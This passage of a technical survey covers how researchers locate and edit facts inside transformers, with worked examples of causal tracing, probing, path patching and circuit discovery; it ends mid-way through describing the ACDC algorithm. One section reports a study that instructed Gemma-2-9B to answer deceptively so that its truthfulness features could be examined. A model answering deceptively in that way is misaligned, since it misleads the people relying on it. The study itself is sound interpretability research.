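# Locating and editing concepts inside transformer models, and how far the methods transfer

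## What a concept inside a transformer is, and what locating and editing one means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, using its internal states and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A common project has two steps. The first, locating (or localisation), is finding where a model represents a fact or concept. The second, editing, is changing the model at that place so that its behaviour changes predictably. Both terms cover several distinct claims, and evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

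### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model that has learned where the Space Needle is continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues used close variants of this prompt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to explain how such a model recalls a fact.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the transformer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP), and both add their output to that vector. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

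$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + m_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)},$$

with $m$ the MLP's contribution and $a$ that of the attention heads. Unrolled over all layers, this makes the final state the original token vector plus a long sum of contributions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central, because it lets researchers ask what each component added. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that behaves roughly like a linear map for any fixed input.) A later component can still cancel an earlier one by writing its negative, so a large contribution is not always a contribution that survives.

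Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at $i$, with $W_O$ a learned matrix. The condition $j \le i$ holds in GPT-style models, which read left to right: a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the model has to predict the city at the word "of", several positions after the name. Some head must therefore carry information about the Space Needle forward. The last token of "Space Needle" also has a special status, since it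 is the first position at which the model has seen the whole name.

The MLP works on each position separately:

$$m_i = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. $W_1$ usually expands the vector into a much larger space and $W_2$ brings it back. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work as a lookup table. In their account the activations after $W_1$ act as a key that identifies the subject, $W_2$ returns a value that encodes what the model knows about it, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

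Finally, the model converts the last position's final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Experiments on a fact usually measure the probability of the answer, here "Seattle", and how much it changes when researchers interfere with the computation.

### Computation graphs, circuits and features

Researchers draw a model as a computation graph to identify which parts matter. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) gives this graph one node per component and an edge from one component to another whenever the output of the first is part of the input of the second. Researchers choose what counts as a component. Studies of language models mostly use whole attention heads and MLPs, while *MINAR* uses single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the same graph with operations as nodes and activations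 flowing along the edges.

A circuit is a small subgraph that is enough to produce a given behaviour. For the Space Needle prompt, it might include a few middle-layer MLPs at the end of the name and the heads that carry their output to the token "of". Barez and colleagues separate circuits for a capability, such as naming the city any landmark is in, from circuits for a single query. The difference matters for editing because a circuit that explains the model's answer to one prompt may not explain its answer to a rewording.

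A feature is a direction or learned unit in activation space that responds to one recognisable property. If $\phi$ is the direction, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the property is present in state $h$. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature causally affect behaviour. Researchers commonly use the term more loosely. For example, a sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers call its thousands of entries "features" before intervening on any of them.

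The usual reason to look for directions rather than individual neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its state has dimensions. The features' directions cannot then all be at right angles, so the model uses nearly orthogonal ones, which interfere with one another somewhat. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. When only the first feature is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When two features are active at once, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if few features are active together. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things (polysemanticity), though Barez and colleagues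 note that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, which remains a hypothesis in large language models.

### Three kinds of concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts. At least three different kinds of thing fit this definition.

A *stored association* links a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the object has to come from the model's weights. After an edit, the model should answer, say, "Paris", however a user phrases the question.

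A *direction for a property* represents something that varies from input to input, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. A common way to find one is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Editing here usually means steering, which adds the direction to the activations or removes it while the model runs, without changing the weights. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

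A *computed variable* is a quantity the model works out from the input in front of it. He and colleagues studied one in a graph neural network (a network that updates a vector for each node of an input graph from the vectors of its neighbours). They trained it to find shortest-path distances from a source node, in the manner of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, whose update is

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv}),$$

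where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge. Suppose the edges are A–B with length 2, B–C with length 3 and A–C with length 7, and A is the source. After one step C has distance 7; after two it has 5, because the route through B is shorter. No weight stores the number 5. A researcher can overwrite it for one input, but a permanent edit would have to change the procedure.

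The same study shows how easily an observer can misjudge which variables a model contains. He and colleagues trained a second network to predict both distance and reachability, meaning whether any path leads from the source to a node. It classified reachability perfectly on the test graphs, but it had no separate search for reachable nodes. Its reachability output was −0.2927 times the value of a neuron that held the internal distance, plus 2.6463. This output is positive when the neuron's value is below about 9, so the network classifies a node as unreachable when its internal distance is very large.

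### Decodable, used, stored, editable

Suppose a researcher says that a model "represents the city of the Space Needle" at the last token of the name, in some middle layer. This could mean any of four things:

- **Decodable:** a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict "Seattle" from the state at that site.
- **Used:** the model's answer depends on that state, so damaging or replacing the state changes the probability of "Seattle".
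- **Stored:** the weights at that site hold the association and would supply it whenever the subject comes up.
- **Editable:** some change at that site makes the model give another city.

Decodability is the cheapest to test. A linear probe is a learned function $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ fitted to labelled activations, and high accuracy shows that the information is present. Whether anything downstream reads it is another matter. One way to find out is amnesic probing, which removes the component of the state along the probe's direction $w$,

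$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and then checks whether behaviour changes.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such tests where the right answer is known in advance. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions cut no accuracy. Blocking the single attention connection from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, against 0.014 for a randomly chosen connection. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance directions do take part in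 computing where the head attends. The removal test therefore shows only that the model can do without those directions in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that a model may hold the same information in more than one place, so removing one copy without effect does not prove that the copy was unused. The bracket models were also tiny, with two layers and one head per layer.

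The gap is less extreme in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model with nine billion parameters, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing equally large sets that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%. The contrast is partly built in, because features entered the shared set only if the answer was sensitive to them. It also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the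 data and tested them on the other half, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Alignment with the probe is thus a poor guide to which features drive the answer, although removing probe-aligned features does change some answers.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to recover. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined a vision transformer that counts objects in simple synthetic images. They copied the middle-layer state of one object from a two-object image into the matching position of a one-object image. The predicted count changed from 1 to 2, even though that object was present in both images. Probes on such middle-layer states could not recover the count precisely. Probes on the final layers recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but copying states in those layers did not change the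 prediction. A researcher who relied on probes alone would have picked the wrong layers to edit. The probes may explain part of the mismatch, since a linear classifier can miss information that the model encodes in another form.

Showing that a concept is stored somewhere in the model, and not just used there, requires going from states to weights. A state exists only while the model processes a particular input. If the state after layer 15 carries "Seattle", the weights of layer 15 may have written it, or layer 9 may have written it and the residual stream passed it along. The layer that a method identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool that applies causal tracing, a method that restores clean states one at a time in a run with a corrupted subject. The trace identified layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but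 layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of an Eiffel Tower fact gave layers 12, 16 and 20. If one layer held the fact, the result should not vary this much. These results are still compatible with the looser idea that a band of middle layers stores the fact jointly, which is closer to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

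The place where a model uses a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares these places in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers that mattered most for recall (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because causal importance fell after the early-to-middle layers but edits kept working in layers well past those.

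*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to inferring a concept's location from a successful edit. Wang and Veitch tested whether truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 language model with 1,024 attention heads, sits in the 16 heads where probes detect it best. With a standard steering method, steering those heads worked much better than steering random ones, which suggested that it does. They then used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Edits at 16 random heads often did as well as edits at the probe-selected ones, and about as well as adjusting all the heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they drew at random, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads did slightly better only on multiple-choice scores.

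An effective edit therefore shows that the site can influence the behaviour. This is easy to achieve in a transformer, because every head writes into the same residual stream and well-chosen changes at many sites can alter the output. A stored association, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, might be less spread out than truthfulness, which is a property of an answer, but that has to be tested separately.

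### Attention over a graph

None of these definitions requires the input to be text. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and bonds, or papers and citations. A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node and updates it by message passing. Each neighbour sends a message, the node combines the messages in a way that ignores their order (such as a sum or a minimum), and a learned function computes the new vector from the old one and the combined message. A graph transformer is a transformer whose tokens are the nodes or edges of a graph. It needs information about which nodes are connected, because plain attention treats its tokens as an unordered set. Designers can supply this structure as a mask on attention, a bias added to the attention scores, or identifiers attached to the tokens. *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues,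 2022) uses identifiers.

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows how close the two architectures are. With one head, and with normalisation and scaling left out, a transformer layer over a set of nodes $V$ computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \in V} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j + M_{ij})}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(q_i \cdot k_u + M_{iu})}.$$

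If the mask $M$ is zero everywhere, each node attends to all the others. Now set $M_{ij} = -\infty$ wherever $i$ and $j$ are not neighbours, counting every node as its own neighbour. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, those terms vanish from both sums, and what remains is

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big).$$

This is message passing. The message from $j$ is $A_{ij} v_j$, the sum combines the messages and the MLP performs the update. For example, if the exponentiated scores for node 1 in the chain 1–2–3 are 1, 2 and 5, then without a mask node 1 gives the three nodes weights of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. The mask excludes node 3, so the weights become 1/3, 2/3 and 0. Node 3 can still influence node 1, but only through node 2, one layer later.

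In this view, a GPT-style language model is a masked case. In its graph, each token receives connections from every earlier one, so "of" can draw on "Needle" but not the reverse. The equivalence covers only message passing that weights neighbours by attention. The Bellman–Ford network above takes a minimum over its neighbours instead, and no mask on softmax attention reproduces that exactly.

Methods might carry over from language models to graph models because the two have nearly the same update rule. Copying a state from one run into another, cutting an edge of the computation graph and adding a direction to a vector are all operations on that rule. In early 2025, El, Choudhury and colleagues wrote in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* that tools of this kind were lacking for graph models. A year later, He and colleagues had adapted automated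 circuit discovery to graph neural networks. Other parts of the procedure are specific to language. A molecule has no last subject token at which to look for a fact, and a network that labels every node has no single final position from which to read the answer. He and colleagues had to average each connection's score over all the nodes of the input graph to find which connections mattered.

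## Tracing which internal states carry a fact

Causal tracing tests which internal states a model uses when it recalls a fact. It corrupts the model's information about the subject, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and its results are a large part of the evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

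### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on it three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves every internal state and records the probability $P$ of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model still receives "is in the city of" intact, but it has lost most of the information about which landmark the prompt names. The probability falls to $P_*$.
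3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the subject again but overwrites the state at one position $i$ and layer $l$ with the clean state $h_i^{(l)}$. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and corrupted states. Call the resulting probability $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}$.

The indirect effect of the state is the probability it wins back, and the total effect is the probability that the corruption cost:

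$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h} - P_*, \qquad \text{TE} = P - P_*.$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide one by the other to get the fraction recovered:

$$\frac{\text{IE}}{\text{TE}} = \frac{P_{*,\,\text{clean } h} - P_*}{P - P_*}.$$

In their trace of the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose restoring one state raised it to 0.70 (a figure made up for illustration). The indirect effect would be 0.70 − 0.001 = 0.699, and the recovered fraction would be 0.699/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.76. A fraction of 0 means restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean-run probability.

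The fraction makes facts comparable when the model's confidence varies widely between them, but it becomes unstable when the total effect is small, because the denominator is close to zero. If the model cannot answer correctly, there is nothing to trace. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, tested how well two GPT-2 models could judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. The models did poorly and their traces showed no pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, their traces were clear, with strong effects from states at the verb and the object as well as the subject.

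A full trace repeats the restored run for every position and layer. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens ("Needle" splits into "Need" and "le"), so a 48-layer model has 432 states to restore. Meng and colleagues also used ten draws of noise, which makes more than 4,000 runs for a single fact. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes such causal methods as rigorous but says they require a lot of computation. Causal tracing also cannot list what a model believes, because it handles only one fact at a time and the researcher has to choose that fact beforehand, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

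### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The correct token's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two groups of states had large indirect effects.

The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. The early site is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, even though the subject's other tokens were still noisy.

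To see which components had written the decisive information into the residual stream, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last prompt token, where its effect peaked around layer 32. Restoring it there raised the probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

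Restoring a clean state at layer 5 also gives the MLPs in later layers cleaner input, which makes their output cleaner, so part of the effect credited to layer 5 may come from those MLPs. To test this, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at that token in the corrupted run, then restored the clean state at layer 5 while holding the later MLPs' outputs at the recorded values. If the answer still recovers, the restored state already held the information the rest of the model needs. Otherwise, the state depended on further processing by the MLPs.

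With the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. Recall therefore depends on what the MLPs between those two ranges do to the subject's representation. The experiment supports only part of Meng and colleagues' lookup-table account. It shows that the MLPs are needed at that token, but not that attention heads copy the MLPs' output to the end of the prompt.

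These are averages, and individual facts often look different. In the same study, the decisive token for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of single facts lack the division between early MLPs and late attention. One reason may be that a model can give a right answer without recalling it. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it might recall "Sweden" or guess it from the Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces datasets that separate such cases. Traces of exact recall showed the familiar site in the middle MLPs. Guesses and rules of thumb depended on late MLPs at the last token of the prompt, so a sample of correct answers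 that mixes them with exact recall will blur the trace.

Researchers have nevertheless found the two sites in many later models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports both in four models, though the early peak was weaker in those that fill in masked tokens. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and mostly found the early MLP site in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, the early attention layers at the last subject token also had large effects.

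It is less clear what that means, because two of their tests disagreed. Severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the severed layers, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero instead. Blocking early attention this way sharply reduced the number of subject-related words they could read from the model, and they concluded that Qwen stores many facts in early attention. But early attention also combines the pieces of a name at its last token, which Meng and colleagues suggested as one explanation for the strong early attention they saw in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. If attention fails to assemble the name, the MLPs cannot look it up, even if they store all the facts.

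Tracing can be finer in mixture-of-experts models, where each MLP block contains many separate networks (experts) and only a few run for any given token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing Qwen3-30B-A3B identified layer 44 and, within it, one expert that repeatedly contributed more to factual answers than the other experts active in that layer.

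### Choices that change the trace

Causal tracing is one version of activation patching, and different versions can produce different results on the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several versions in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

A researcher can corrupt the subject by adding noise to it or by swapping it for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out, and across settings it was two to five times lower than with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave clearer results.

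Zhang and Nanda worry that noise may disrupt the model's internal mechanisms as well as hide the subject, because the model was never trained on such inputs. They found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the correct name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name an average attention of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the heads showed the same pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

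Swapping has a drawback too, because it traces only the difference between two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a state that encodes "landmark" is the same in both runs, and restoring it changes nothing. This may account for part of the lower peak. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this selectivity as an advantage, provided the researcher keeps in mind what the two prompts have in common. They also warn that if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original study, the model can still give the right answer.

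**Whether to restore or remove information.** Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and put corrupted states into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example why the results can differ. Suppose that component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

| | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
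| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer is lost |
| C needs only one of them | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient, so causal tracing can miss a component that works only together with others. Corrupting a state tests whether it is necessary, but tests that remove information can miss a component that has a backup. Language models do have backups; for example, in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, after researchers disabled a component, others made up for about 70% of its effect.

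**How to measure the answer.** Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, the logit. Many researchers measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Rome". If these were the only two possible answers and $\Delta$ were the difference, the probability of the right one would be

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Raising $\Delta$ from −6 to −4 adds less than 2 percentage points to $P$, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. A component that always adds 2 to $\Delta$ can therefore look negligible or decisive, depending on what the rest of the model contributes.

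The choice affects one of the main claims about the early site, that it lies at the *last* token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the last token's effects were 4.3 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.2 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.7 and 0.8, so the middle tokens mattered slightly more by logit difference.

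Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered that answer's probability to 0.03, no state can lower it by more than another 0.03. Both pairs of authors prefer the logit difference for these reasons, but it can also mislead. A corrupted model often favours the wrong answer, so an intervention that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery.

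Meng and colleagues restored MLPs and attention in windows of ten layers because restoring single layers had so little effect. The peak they plot at layer 17 for MLPs is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

A wide window can also make a site look stronger than its layers are individually. In the two-answer formula, suppose corruption leaves $\Delta$ at −4, a probability of 1.8%, and three MLP layers each add 1.5 to $\Delta$ when restored. Restoring any one of them raises the probability to 7.6%, a gain of 5.8 points, so the three separate gains total about 17 points. Restoring all three together brings $\Delta$ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, a gain of 60 points. The joint effect is about three and a half times the sum of the separate ones, even though the contributions to $\Delta$ are additive.

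Zhang and Nanda made this comparison on GPT-2 XL, using noise corruption and measuring probability as in the original study. Windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, and the single-layer trace had only a weak peak at layer 15. They usually found a gap of at least 20% with other metrics and corruptions too, so the shape of the probability curve cannot fully explain it. They suggest two other explanations. Restoring a run of layers stops corrupted information from re-entering through the layers in between, and neighbouring layers may carry out a computation together that none of them can do alone. If the second explanation is right, the window has revealed a real effect of the layers as a group, but the trace gives no reason to single out the middle layer.

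### The same fact in other words

The wording of a prompt can change which layer a trace picks out. In the *KnowledgeDebugger* examples on GPT-2 XL, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" traced to layer 12 and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" traced to layer 20.

Such cases show that the peak of a single trace is not reliable evidence of where a fact is located. They do not show how often the peak moves or by how much, because they cover only a few prompts that the researchers chose by hand, on one model. They also give only one layer per wording, so we cannot tell how much that layer would change with a different draw of noise. If the effect is nearly the same across a broad band of layers, a trivial difference could move the peak from layer 12 to layer 20. The wordings also differ in more than style. In two Space Needle prompts containing "downtown", "Seattle"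 was already among the model's ten leading candidates at layers 2 and 3, long before the traced layers. The researchers suspect a simple association between the two words, since the early appearance vanished when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. They call for a proper study before drawing firm conclusions, and note that the traces still tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

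The layer where the trace peaks also varies from fact to fact. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 28 layers, many traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that the averages suggest. Causal tracing is therefore more reliable for describing a band of layers across many facts than for choosing a layer for one fact. Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit is a separate question.

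### From the name to the answer

A trace shows which states matter, but not how the model gets from "Space Needle" to "Seattle". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied those steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their main tool, attention knockout, sets the last position's attention scores for chosen earlier positions to $-\infty$ in a band of layers, so that no information can pass directly from those positions to the last one. A drop in the answer's probability then shows that the model was moving important information along that route.

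For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer (here, "Apple") by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues drew on these and further experiments to describe recall as three processes.

*Subject enrichment* takes place at the last token of the subject's name. Applying the model's final readout to the state there, as though it came from the last layer, gives a score for each token, and the 50 highest-scoring tokens indicate what the state contains. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, they included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced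 it by less than 30%. The model seems to load many facts about the subject at this point, whatever the question is.

*Relation propagation* brings the question itself ("is owned by") to the last position. It happens before the information about the subject arrives.

*Attribute extraction* selects the fact needed to answer the query. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the subject lowered this to 30%. The right answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's state, so the heads did more than pass on the subject's leading attribute. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head directly mapped the subject to the answer.

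This account fits the traces well, since enrichment matches the early site and extraction matches the late one. However, the MLPs involved in enrichment start lower in the model than Meng and colleagues' middle layers, and attention heads appear to store some associations themselves, whereas the earlier hypothesis had them only copying. The evidence for what a state contains is weaker than the knockout evidence because it relies on reading an intermediate state as though it were the last, which is a poor approximation in the early layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has kept this outline and found that several mechanisms contribute additively to the answer. In this later work, researchers have also isolated the information about the relation at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts.

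Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at enrichment in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 facts for each. They first tested how soon the subject's state is ready by copying the state at a given layer into all the layers above it and checking whether the answer stayed the same. On average the state was ready by layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 20.

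They then searched for a set of layers just sufficient for the model to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the subject's state only through the chosen layers and gave the skipped layers the corresponding states for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, with paths averaging about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as one step. The layers were often not adjacent, as a third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

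When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue to the top of the model, they found a different path for the same fact in 80% of cases in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and deeper. They match the second row of the table above, where either of two components is enough, so disabling one path may not remove the fact. The researchers do not know whether the models use the alternative paths when nobody intervenes. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the researchers stopped feeding the other subject's states into the skipped layers, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9.

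## Extracting the circuit that produces a behaviour

Causal tracing identifies MLPs at the subject and attention near the end of the prompt, but it does not test the connection between them. To describe a mechanism, a researcher has to test the connections between components (the edges of the computation graph) as well as the components themselves (its nodes).

Changing one state changes everything that depends on it. Suppose component A adds 1 to the output and also feeds component B, which adds twice A's value, so the output is 3. Setting A to 0 everywhere lowers the output by 3. The output falls by only 1 if B still receives A's original value, and by 2 if only B receives the new value. One third of A's effect is therefore direct, and two thirds passes through B. Path patching measures these direct and indirect effects separately. It takes a component's output from a run on a different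 prompt and sends it only along chosen paths, leaving the component's other connections unchanged.

### A circuit found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, which means completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of such prompts, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The researchers took replacement activations from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the clue that one name appears twice.

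They worked backwards from the output.

1. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had large positive effects. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.
2. They then looked for the reason that the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those paths patched, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". In the normal run, then, these four heads suppress attention to the repeated name.
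3. Patching the paths into the values of those four heads led to earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", others to the word after it. What they pass on is mainly the *position* of the first "John". Altering that position signal reproduced at least 88% of the effect of patching the four suppressing heads, while changing the name and keeping its position reproduced less than 8%.

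The circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the other name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads set to their average activations, it kept 87% of the logit difference.

The circuit also suggests how to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence that repeated "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

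When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They left the MLPs out of the circuit, although disabling all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail at the task. That omission would be more serious for a stored fact, where the answer is not in the prompt and the MLPs are the leading candidates for supplying it.

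### Testing every edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of time and judgement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for a circuit's connections. It needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. Let $G$ be the full computation graph and $H$ the part that remains as ACDC removes connections, initially all of $G$.

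1. Start at the output node and work back towards the input.
2. For each edge into the current node, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Call the resulting graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
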